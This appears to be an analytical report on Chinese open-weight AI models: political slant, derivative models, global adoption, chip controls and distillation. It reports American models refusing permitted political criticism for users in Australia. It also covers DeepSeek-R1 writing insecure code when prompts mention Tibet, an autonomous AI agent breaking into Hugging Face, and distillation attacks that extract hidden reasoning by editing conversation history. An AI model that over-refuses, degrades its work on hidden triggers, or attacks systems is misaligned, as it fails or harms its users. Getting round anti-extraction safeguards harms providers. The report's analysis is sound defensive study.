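|---|---|
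| Claude Sonnet | 68.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus | 88.2 |

The percentages show how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, whether by a wide or narrow margin. Nine human judges, who didn't know which answer was which, chose GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. Waight and colleagues also found that, across 37 countries, answers in a country's own language tended to be more favourable where the press was less free. They repeated the main audits with newer models and got the same results. Ozerov's test independently confirmed the effect of asking in Chinese.

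American models also refuse some requests to criticise foreign governments. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested ten models, nearly all American. The testers worked from Australia and asked for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about freer countries.

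Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did the same, and once explained that criticising leaders could be illegal in China. The sample is small, but these American models were applying foreign speech restrictions to people in Australia. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can avoid this behaviour.

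Western companies have also introduced slants into their models. Waight and colleagues note that xAI admitted that a change to Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic, and that Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after some proved historically inaccurate. These slants differ between companies, whereas Chinese law pushes every lab in the same direction on the same subjects.

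Outside those subjects, models don't divide neatly by country. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave models more than 400 international crisis scenarios. DeepSeek's choices resembled those of Gemini, Qwen2 and a small Llama model, and all four were more hawkish than GPT-4o.

### What derivative models inherit

The House committees' report assumes that derivative models keep the original's behaviour, but this seems to depend on how developers make the derivative. Further training starts with the Chinese model's parameters and may change them only slightly, whereas distillation can start with a different model.

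Ozerov found that some further-trained versions of Qwen were less favourable to China than the original, although their answers sometimes still reflected its slant. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a distillation experiment by the American company CTGT, which trained a model for financial work on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. The distilled model had not inherited the censorship. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the distilled model answered that the evidence showed "internment-type facilities".

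However, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Naseh and colleagues that R1's censorship passed to models distilled from it. The training examples could explain the difference, since answers about options pricing contain little about Xinjiang. The starting model could also explain it, because DeepSeek built some of its distilled models on Qwen, which may already have had a slant. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. Results for an original model may not apply to its derivative, so a company has to test the derivative it plans to use.

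### Customer service and code

Most business use does not involve these subjects. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) found that Chinese models complied better with China's content rules in every category, though Chinese and Western models behaved much alike in commercial situations. Ozerov found that Chinese models usually refused less and endorsed fewer official positions when they ran inside software for coding agents.

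Problems can still appear where a user doesn't expect politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Ozerov found models inserting official terms that imply Taiwan belongs to China in some routine tasks, and OpenAI's latest image model did so too. An airline or online shop could easily publish such a term without noticing. The risk is greater for companies that use models to write news summaries, teaching materials or assessments of Chinese political risk, because the slant can affect the substance of that work.

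Political words in a prompt may also affect the code a model writes. The security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 coding tasks with and without details about the customer, such as a location in Tibet or a link to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In one example from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, R1 wrote secure payment software when the prompt didn't place the financial institution in Tibet. When the prompt did, R1 wrote passwords or similar secrets directly into the code, handled user data insecurely and produced invalid code.

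In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when prompts had no politically sensitive details, compared with 16 percent for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code when prompts touch on topics China considers politically sensitive* reports that R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that CrowdStrike ran 50 tasks five times with each of 121 combinations of details, a total of 30,250 tests. Each combination was therefore tested 250 times, so 27.2 percent means 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than at the 19 percent rate.

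With 121 combinations, a few would have looked bad by chance. But CrowdStrike saw the code get worse with several sensitive subjects, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which is harder to explain by chance. CrowdStrike suspects an accidental side effect of training the model to comply with Chinese rules, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports, and does not allege deliberate sabotage. DeepSeek's later models may not have the problem, since R1 dates from January 2025. A company can easily check by running its own coding tasks with and without the sensitive words. It needs to review the code for security flaws anyway, given how often the Western model produced them even when the prompt didn't mention Tibet.

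## Who uses Chinese open-weight models outside China?

Programmers, scientists and companies in many countries use Chinese open-weight models, and by every major count they now download them more than American ones. The number of users is unknown because developers don't necessarily receive usage data from models running on other people's servers. Researchers instead count downloads, derivative models, scientific papers and traffic through public marketplaces. The download counts seem to conflict, with estimates of China's share ranging from 17 to 56 percent.

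Most of the download figures come from Hugging Face. They show where a model's developer is based but don't show where the people downloading it live. Because China blocks the site, most of the downloads probably come from outside China.

### Why the download counts disagree

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) analysed Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. In the final year, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads of new models and American developers had 15.8 percent. Hugging Face's spring 2026 report gave Chinese models 41 percent of the past year's downloads, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* put the American share at 36.5 percent. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese models by March 2026 and 723 million of American ones.

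| Count | Period | Models included | China (percent) | US (percent) | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Aug 2024 – Aug 2025 | All kinds, under a year old | 17.1 | 15.8 | 1.1 |
| Hugging Face | Feb 2025 – Feb 2026 | All kinds | 41 | 36.5 | 1.1 |
| The Decoder | 2025 | All kinds, under a year old | 44.2 | 27.9 | 1.6 |
| Lambert and Brand | Nov 2023 – Mar 2026 | About 1,500 language models | 56 | 35 | 1.6 |

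The top two rows differ less than they seem to, since China's share is about a tenth larger than the American share in both. Longpre and colleagues gave no country to models from individual users and international online groups, which had 57.6 percent of downloads. China had 40 percent of the remaining downloads and the United States had 37 percent, almost exactly Hugging Face's figures. Hugging Face's report says that models without a clear home country account for about half of all downloads over the past four years, so its 41 percent calculation probably left out many of these models or assigned them to countries.

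Many of these models are repackaged versions of well-known ones. For example, the account lmstudio-community, which had 16.4 percent of the year's downloads, publishes compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. The 17.1 percent figure does not count downloads of its Qwen copies as Chinese.

Longpre and colleagues also counted each user at most once per model per day. The project's public dashboard uses raw counts, and The Decoder's table appears to do the same. The table implies about 6.1 billion downloads in 2025, while the paper reports 2.2 billion over more than five years. Repeat downloads must therefore make up a large part of the raw total. Removing them keeps test scripts that fetch the same file all day from inflating the count, but it also hides some real use, since a company that loads Qwen onto a thousand new servers may count as one download.

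Lambert and Brand's percentages are higher because the two count only language models from known developers in the United States, China and Europe. They leave out image generators and embedding models, which convert text into numbers for search. Their totals go back to November 2023, when few people used Chinese models. In the 12 months to March 2026, Chinese models gained about 1.05 billion downloads and American models about 550 million.

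The data exclude unusual spikes up to July 2025 but not after that, and China overtook the United States in late July 2025, so some of the growth since then may be noise. This change in method can't explain the whole trend, because China's share of new derivative models also rose, from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026.

This lead is mostly due to Alibaba, whose Qwen models had 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models. The other Chinese developers together had about 208 million, less than a third of the American total. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax publish some of the world's strongest open-weight models but have relatively few downloads.

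### Tiny models and automated downloads

Hugging Face analysed its data again in August 2026, this time for the year to date. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports that Qwen models had about 2.045 billion downloads on the site, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion, but that figure includes other platforms such as ModelScope, so it covers many users in China. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compares Alibaba's figure with the Hugging Face figures for Google and Meta, which exaggerates Alibaba's lead.

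Most Hugging Face downloads are of models far smaller than the ones that make news. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads, while those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. The small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022.

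Software makes many of these downloads without anyone choosing a model. For example, Longpre and colleagues report that automatic tests for vLLM, a program for serving models, download a small Meta model that hardly anyone uses. Coding agents now download models from Hugging Face too.

Download counts can understate how many people use large models, because a cloud company can download Kimi K3 once and serve it to a million people. Hugging Face warns that its data do not measure API use, private deployments or market share.

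Derivative models are better evidence that developers are working with a model, since someone has to train or convert each one. In August, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times Meta's total, and 82,506 for Google, according to Constellation Research. Qwen had more than 170,000 by 1 December, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). However, many derivatives are simple format conversions, and many have hardly any users.

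### Traffic on OpenRouter

Lambert and Brand obtained data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on the number of tokens processed by each month's ten most used open models. Chinese models' share of these tokens rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August because its Llama models had dropped out of the top ten, though some people may still have been using them.

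The most popular developers on OpenRouter are different from those on Hugging Face. DeepSeek had 31.1 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026. Xiaomi had 27.2 percent with a model released the month before, which had few downloads on Hugging Face. OpenRouter users tend to choose large models that they could not run themselves, whereas most Qwen downloads are of small models.

By mid-2026 Chinese models also led the closed American ones on OpenRouter. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that the six most popular models were all Chinese and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came seventh. But OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because its users and models are limited and its figures overrepresent models that lack an API elsewhere. Large companies usually buy Claude or GPT from the developer or a big cloud provider, and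 those requests don't appear in OpenRouter's data.

Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and applications, also publishes figures. 龙 reports that open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests on Vercel's platform in June 2026. That share includes American and European open models, so the Chinese share must be lower.

### Which models scientists choose

Scientific papers usually name the models used and often give the authors' institutions, so they can show who uses which models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched the full text of 21 million articles published up to June 2026.

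A program searched for the names of 98 model families and found at least one in 339,787 papers. Some names, such as Gemini and Solar, have other meanings, so a text classifier checked whether the passages were about a language model, which left 220,844 papers. Another classifier separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one, leaving 178,531. Dunivin then removed statements in which authors disclosed using AI to help write the paper, and kept only papers dated January 2023 or later, which left 157,446.

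To train the first two classifiers, Dunivin labelled 150 passages by hand for each task and checked that DeepSeek V4 Flash labelled them in much the same way. DeepSeek then labelled 1,500 passages per task as training examples. The classifiers matched DeepSeek's labels about 90 percent of the time on passages they had not seen. Dunivin hid the model's name in each passage so that the classifiers could not rely on a name such as "Qwen" to predict use.

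About 40 percent of the papers used only one model family. These papers are the best evidence of what researchers prefer, because a paper that compares ten models may include Qwen just for completeness. The table gives the percentage of papers that used each family in the first half of 2026.

| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44.2 | 64.6 |
| Qwen | 22.0 | 62.1 |
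| Llama | 8.6 | 41.3 |
| Gemini | 6.2 | 32.9 |
| Claude | 4.0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek | 3.0 | 26.2 |
| Mistral | 0.8 | 12.1 |

In 2023, GPT's share of papers involving a single model family was 80.9 percent. Open-weight models reached 44.0 percent in 2026, and about three-fifths of those were Chinese. Llama and Mistral both declined from 2025 to 2026, so a general move towards open models does not fully explain the change.

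Dunivin could identify the country of the first or last author's institution for 48,129 single-family papers, and used a statistical model to estimate how likely each group was to choose each type of model, adjusting for publication date and research field. These are the estimates for 2026, in percent.

| Type of model used | Chinese institution | No link to China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight | 37.1 | 9.2 |
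| Other open-weight | 15.0 | 18.5 |
| Closed | 47.9 | 72.3 |

A third group of papers had a first or last author with a Chinese name but no known Chinese institution. These papers used Chinese open-weight models 15.4 percent of the time.

Papers from Chinese institutions were four times as likely to rely on a Chinese open-weight model as papers with no link to China. But use among papers with no link to China also grew quickly, from 0.3 percent in 2023 to 9.2 percent. Chinese institutions produced only about a quarter of the sample's papers in 2026, so a rough calculation suggests that somewhat under half of the papers relying on Chinese open-weight models came from institutions outside China.

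The true proportion is probably lower, because Dunivin could find the author's country for only 39.5 percent of the Qwen papers from 2026. Recent papers by authors with Chinese names were especially likely to lack this information, so the sample probably leaves out many papers from China.

Dunivin cannot tell why the groups chose differently. Researchers at Chinese institutions used Llama and other foreign open-weight models slightly less than researchers with no link to China, so a preference for openness does not explain the difference. Chinese institutions can't easily buy access to GPT or Claude, and Qwen is better in Chinese than most foreign open models. Familiarity may also matter. Still, nearly half of the papers from Chinese institutions used closed models, so the barriers to American services evidently do not stop all researchers.

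### What American companies have confirmed

Few companies say which models they use, but Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. At the time, Airbnb's customer-service assistant used 13 models, including some from OpenAI and Google. Chesky said that Airbnb used OpenAI's newest models less in its live service because faster and cheaper ones were available, but he did not say how much of the work Qwen did.

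Cursor, an American company that makes a popular programming tool, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without mentioning that it had built the model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed the connection after a user noticed a Kimi name in the software's traffic. An employee said that about a quarter of the computing used to produce Composer 2 went into the original model and the rest into Cursor's own training. One of the founders admitted that the company should have mentioned Kimi at the launch.

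A programmer using Composer 2 could therefore have been using a model derived from a Chinese one without knowing it. Download counts barely reflect this kind of use, since Cursor needed to download the weights only once. A proposal in Washington would require companies like Cursor to disclose that their models are built on Chinese ones.

Hugging Face has described using a Chinese model to investigate a 2026 break-in to its systems by an autonomous AI agent. Its staff wanted to analyse the attack code, but the safety rules of the leading closed models blocked their requests. They instead used a compressed copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers, The AI Wire reports.

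These cases confirm that well-known American companies use Chinese models for real work, but three companies are too few to show how common this is. All three are technology companies with engineers who can adapt and run a model. A hospital or law firm might find that harder, and might worry more about a Chinese name in its software.

Many companies are also trying to spend less on AI. 龙 cites a UBS estimate from June 2026 that about 60 percent had limited their spending in some way. A common method is to send difficult work to an expensive model and simple requests to a cheap one, which may be Chinese. A count of companies would then include such a company as a user of both Claude and Qwen, without showing how it divides the work between them.

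### South Korea and other countries

The best national figures are for South Korea. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports that the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea studied 1,845 models that South Korean accounts put on Hugging Face between January and August 2026.

| Origin of the base model | 2023 (percent) | January–August 2026 (percent) |
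|---|---|---|
| China | 1.2 | 49.3 |
| United States | 79.5 | 35.9 |

Another 14.9 percent of the 2026 models were based on South Korean ones. Nearly all the Chinese base models were Qwen, which accounted for 46.8 percent of the total. Ma writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but took the figures from the South Korean press. The study counted every published model equally, regardless of how many users it had, so it shows what South Korean developers build on rather than what the public uses.

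South Korean developers chose Qwen even though they had full access to American services and to models from several capable Korean companies. Developers have fewer options in countries that US labs do not serve. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had more than half of the market in Belarus and over 40 percent in Russia, and that people in Africa used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Much of this use may be of DeepSeek's free chatbot, so these figures are weaker evidence of demand for the weights.

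Alibaba also sells Qwen through its cloud business to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa, according to Rai, and some national AI projects, such as Singapore's, have built on it. But Hugging Face's spring report found that models tend to get the most use in the region they come from, partly because they suit local languages. This agrees with the divide in Dunivin's data.

### Have new American open models changed the trend?

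OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, soon after Chinese models had taken the lead in downloads. They became popular quickly. To compare new models fairly, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age:

relative adoption = the model's downloads ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads 30 days after its release. The tenth-ranked model in its class had 500,000 at the same age, and the ratio of the two gives Qwen3.5-4B a score of 4.8. The larger gpt-oss model scored 20.3 after 180 days, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super 11.0 after 60 days, and Z.ai's GLM-5 7.4 after 90 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1.

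A score of 20 is easier to reach where there is little competition. The larger gpt-oss model has 120 billion parameters, and few other models of roughly that size are popular. By May 2026 it had 37.8 million downloads, compared with 6.1 million for the next model in its class. But the smaller gpt-oss model also led its class, which includes several well-known Qwen models.

American models led four of Lambert and Brand's seven size classes in May 2026, two with gpt-oss and two with older Llama models. Qwen led the two smallest classes and DeepSeek the largest. Qwen leads overall because it has popular models in almost every class and because small models get a huge number of downloads.

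China's lead in total downloads grew from 23 million in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026, despite the new American models. Nvidia, the Allen Institute for AI and IBM together had about 54 million downloads over roughly that period, while Qwen had 154 million in February alone. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* argued at the start of 2026 that no rival could overtake Qwen in overall adoption that year, and Hugging Face's figures for the months to August support this.

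Meta and Nvidia released more open models in the summer of 2026, but Chinese models still made up the majority of the most popular open models in Hugging Face's autumn report, published on 1 December. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, gained more than 13,000 likes in its first month, faster than any earlier model on the site. Likes measure attention rather than use, though, and the summer's American releases may take longer to appear in finished products and scientific papers.

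Hugging Face's August analysis found that most American releases with more than 100 billion parameters in 2026 were built on Chinese models, so a model from an American developer is not necessarily an alternative to a Chinese one. If these releases become popular, the American share will rise in counts that classify models by their developer's headquarters, even as American developers depend more on Chinese models.

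## What does each side still take from the other?

Chinese labs still rely on American chips and train their models on American models' answers, while Western labs use Chinese research and model weights. Both forms of Chinese reliance weakened quickly in the second half of 2026 because US officials and companies set out to end them. The exchange of research has changed much less.

### Chip controls since 2022

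The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. The first rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by offering chips with slower data exchange, including the H800s that DeepSeek acquired. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that officials had relied too much on the data-exchange limit and underestimated how far a lab could get with many weaker chips. New rules in October 2023 covered the H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's computing speed.

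In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. The same update added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, leaving Nvidia with billions of dollars of unsold stock, then allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 it agreed to license the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that these sales give China high-end chips it could not otherwise get.

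Beijing has its own reasons to limit the trade, since Nvidia's sales in China take business from Huawei. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. In September officials told the largest technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers turned away the H200 before Beijing approved some purchases by large companies.

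### Renting chips abroad

An engineer in Beijing can train a model on a server in Malaysia without any chip entering China. US rules mainly controlled where chips were shipped, so companies generally treated this as legal. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* calls this practice a perceived "cloud loophole". According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

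On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department closed most of this gap. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), says the aim is to bring the rules on remote access into line with those on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is calculated like this:

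total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The training took two months with 2,048 chips and would have taken five with 760. A lab could still train a model like V3 within the limit, but the largest models of 2026 need far more computation.

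Data centres networked to work as one count together, so a lab can't avoid the limit by renting 700 chips at each of ten linked sites. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to companies with US headquarters. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies this kind of remote access.

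Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot is now looking for capacity in Europe, where the worldwide limit also applies. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

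### Moving to Huawei

Huawei is the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia. In September 2023 it released a phone whose 7-nanometre processor was more advanced than US controls were meant to allow. Its Ascend AI chips are slower than Nvidia's best, so Huawei connects more of them in each system. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 chips calculated about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's system of 72, but used about four times as much electricity.

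Software is a separate obstacle. Any chip with enough memory can store a model's weights, but the programs that do the calculations are written for a particular kind of chip. Suppose a program multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. At two bytes per number, each table takes up 134 megabytes, far more than the small, fast memory beside the chip's arithmetic units can hold. Engineers therefore write a short program called a kernel, which cuts the tables into blocks and loads the next block while the chip works on the current one. The best block size depends on the chip. Huawei arranges its memory and arithmetic units differently from Nvidia, so a kernel tuned for one company's chips has to be rewritten to run on the other's.

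Nvidia has been developing its programming system, CUDA, since 2007, and most AI researchers learned on it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, covers the common operations, but a lab that invents a new way of processing long texts has to write and tune new kernels for each kind of chip. It must also check that the results match across chips, because small differences in rounding can build up over a long training run.

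Switching from Nvidia to Huawei chips is easier for serving a model than for training one. When a model is being served, each group of chips can answer its own users, so a failure interrupts only a few replies. Training requires thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks, and one fault can stop them all. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a model on Huawei chips and had gone back to Nvidia for training, while still using Huawei's for serving. If DeepSeek did train V4 on Huawei chips, as reported, it overcame these problems in less than a year.

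Tencent's experience also fits this difference. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent expects no effect on its cloud business, which mainly runs existing models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further, saying that the company's own chips could already train very large models. Wu has an interest in saying so, since Alibaba plans to list its chip division in Hong Kong. He did not expect production to increase until 2027 or 2028.

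Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips. American pressure may speed up such projects, but Cai Cuihong of Fudan University doubts that this pressure will automatically make Chinese AI stronger. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai expects higher costs first and substitution later, and warns that companies could waste money duplicating one another's work.

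### How distillation works, and what US labs allege

In distillation, a "student" model learns to predict a stronger "teacher" model's answers. The method is often legitimate. Labs routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. US labs object when a competitor distills their models in violation of the terms of service.

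The most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When a model repairs a faulty program, the answer may be one changed line, while the reasoning shows which files it checked and which ideas it rejected. US labs usually show customers only a summary of the reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic measured the difference by training models on Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.8 percent for one trained on summaries. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective but not useless.

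In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. It linked more than 23 million of them to Moonshot, about seven times as many as in February, though better detection could explain some of the increase. OpenAI has also said that users linked to Moonshot tried to extract its models' reasoning.

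The House Homeland Security Committee says that federal investigations support these allegations and that American companies help supply training data for Chinese models. The evidence that someone collected Claude's answers on a large scale is therefore fairly strong, but how much the Chinese models gained is much harder to say. The number of exchanges does not show which ones a lab used in training, or how well its model would have done without them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

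When *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025, the company denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but said that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Chinese officials have called the American allegations groundless. Defenders of the Chinese labs point out that American companies trained their own models on books and websites without asking permission, which may weaken the moral complaint but doesn't settle whether distillation took place.

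### The safeguards of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported on 12 October that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. API accounts created after 31 August cannot edit earlier parts of a conversation with Anthropic's newest models, which had been a way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Older models can't read newer models' reasoning, and a two-stage filter blocks other attempts to extract it. Anthropic sets stricter usage limits on accounts that keep trying and charges them for the blocked requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

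Measures against distillation also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic puts the filter's false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, so a company that sends a million ordinary requests might have up to 1,000 of them blocked and still have to pay for them. Some developers also have to update their software. Anthropic says it has lost meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by turning distillers away.

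OpenAI followed in November, reducing leaks of its models' reasoning to block distillation. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need to see it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong.

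Both companies measured only the attacks they knew about, so their figures leave out undetected methods and any distillation from other companies' models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, notes that Anthropic urged other providers to adopt similar defences, since distillers could otherwise move to less protected services. That shift seems to have happened within weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said that the safeguards had slowed its work and that Google's and Meta's latest models were attractive substitutes.

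### Did these measures delay Chinese models?

According to several reports in late November, Z.ai missed its planned release that month of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One insider partly blamed the new safeguards, and another said the chip rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. The reports also said that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027 if Moonshot lost all its computing capacity abroad. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly estimated in October that losing all access to distillation could increase the company's lag from 3–6 months to 9 months.

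These reports are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Most repeat the same articles by Reuters and The Information, which relied on unnamed insiders. The estimates for Moonshot and DeepSeek also assume a complete loss of access, which had not happened by early December.

The chip rule probably didn't cause GLM-5.5 to miss its November date, because the rule took effect only on 19 November and existing customers of overseas data centres have until February. Z.ai also has Chinese chips of its own. Anthropic's safeguards came early enough to have contributed to the delay. The model's size may also have contributed, since GLM-5.5 is four times as large as GLM-5.4 and large models are often late.

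The best evidence comes from Tencent, whose president, Martin Lau, said publicly that the company's next Hunyuan model would take longer to train because of the chip rule, which "sets everyone back in China." *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) reports that Tencent has also withdrawn from some contracts for computing capacity it had paid for in advance. This is stronger evidence than Lau's statement, because an executive could exaggerate a foreign obstacle to excuse slow progress, but abandoning a prepaid contract costs the company more. Wu said it was too early to know how the rule would affect Qwen, though Alibaba's cloud growth could slow to between 30 and 45 percent.

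The safeguards probably slowed some Chinese labs in the autumn, and the chip rule will probably slow more of them in 2027. Moonshot trains on rented chips abroad, so if the rule matters as much as the insiders believe, it should fall further behind than Z.ai does.

### Joint papers and conferences

Researchers in the two countries still write papers together, although the long period of growth seems to be over. Stanford's AI Index counted about four times as many US–China collaborations in AI in 2021 as in 2010, but the number rose only 2.1 percent from 2020 to 2021. *WIRED* later used an AI tool to sort the papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. It found that 141 of 5,290 papers in 2025 (2.7 percent) had authors from institutions in both countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0 percent) in 2024.

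Each side also uses the other's published work. Among the 2025 papers, *WIRED* counted 106 with authors at Chinese institutions that used Meta's Llama models and 63 with authors at US organisations that used Qwen. Jin and colleagues find that companies in both countries refer to each other's models in their research papers, but modestly favour domestic ones. The AI Index credited 50 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2023 to US institutions and 34 to Chinese ones, so an American researcher who ignored Chinese work would miss much of the most cited research.

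A dispute in March 2026 showed how easily sanctions could interrupt this exchange. NeurIPS, a conference run by an American foundation, announced that it could not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. It pointed authors to a search tool that covered more organisations, including Huawei, than the law required the conference to exclude. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott, and a national science association stopped paying for researchers to attend. Within days the organisers apologised and narrowed the rule. They had a strong reason to give way, because a large share of the conference's papers come from China.

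### Where researchers work

Talent mostly flows from China to the United States, but China keeps more of its researchers than it used to. The think tank MacroPolo studied the researchers who wrote a selective group of NeurIPS papers in 2019 and 2022.

| Percent of top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29 | 47 |
| Work in China | 11 | 28 |
| Work in the United States | 59 | 42 |

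Chinese researchers who have already moved to the US tend to stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed up 100 Chinese researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. Seven of the first 11 people Meta named for its superintelligence lab that year were born in China. The change is mainly among younger researchers who never leave China. A study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside the country.

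Some researchers do return to China. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025. Both governments have made travel harder. Chinese officials have advised leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and since September 2025 the US government has charged employers $100,000 for many new skilled-worker visas. The figures above are too old to show the full effect of either measure.

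### What Western labs learn from Chinese research

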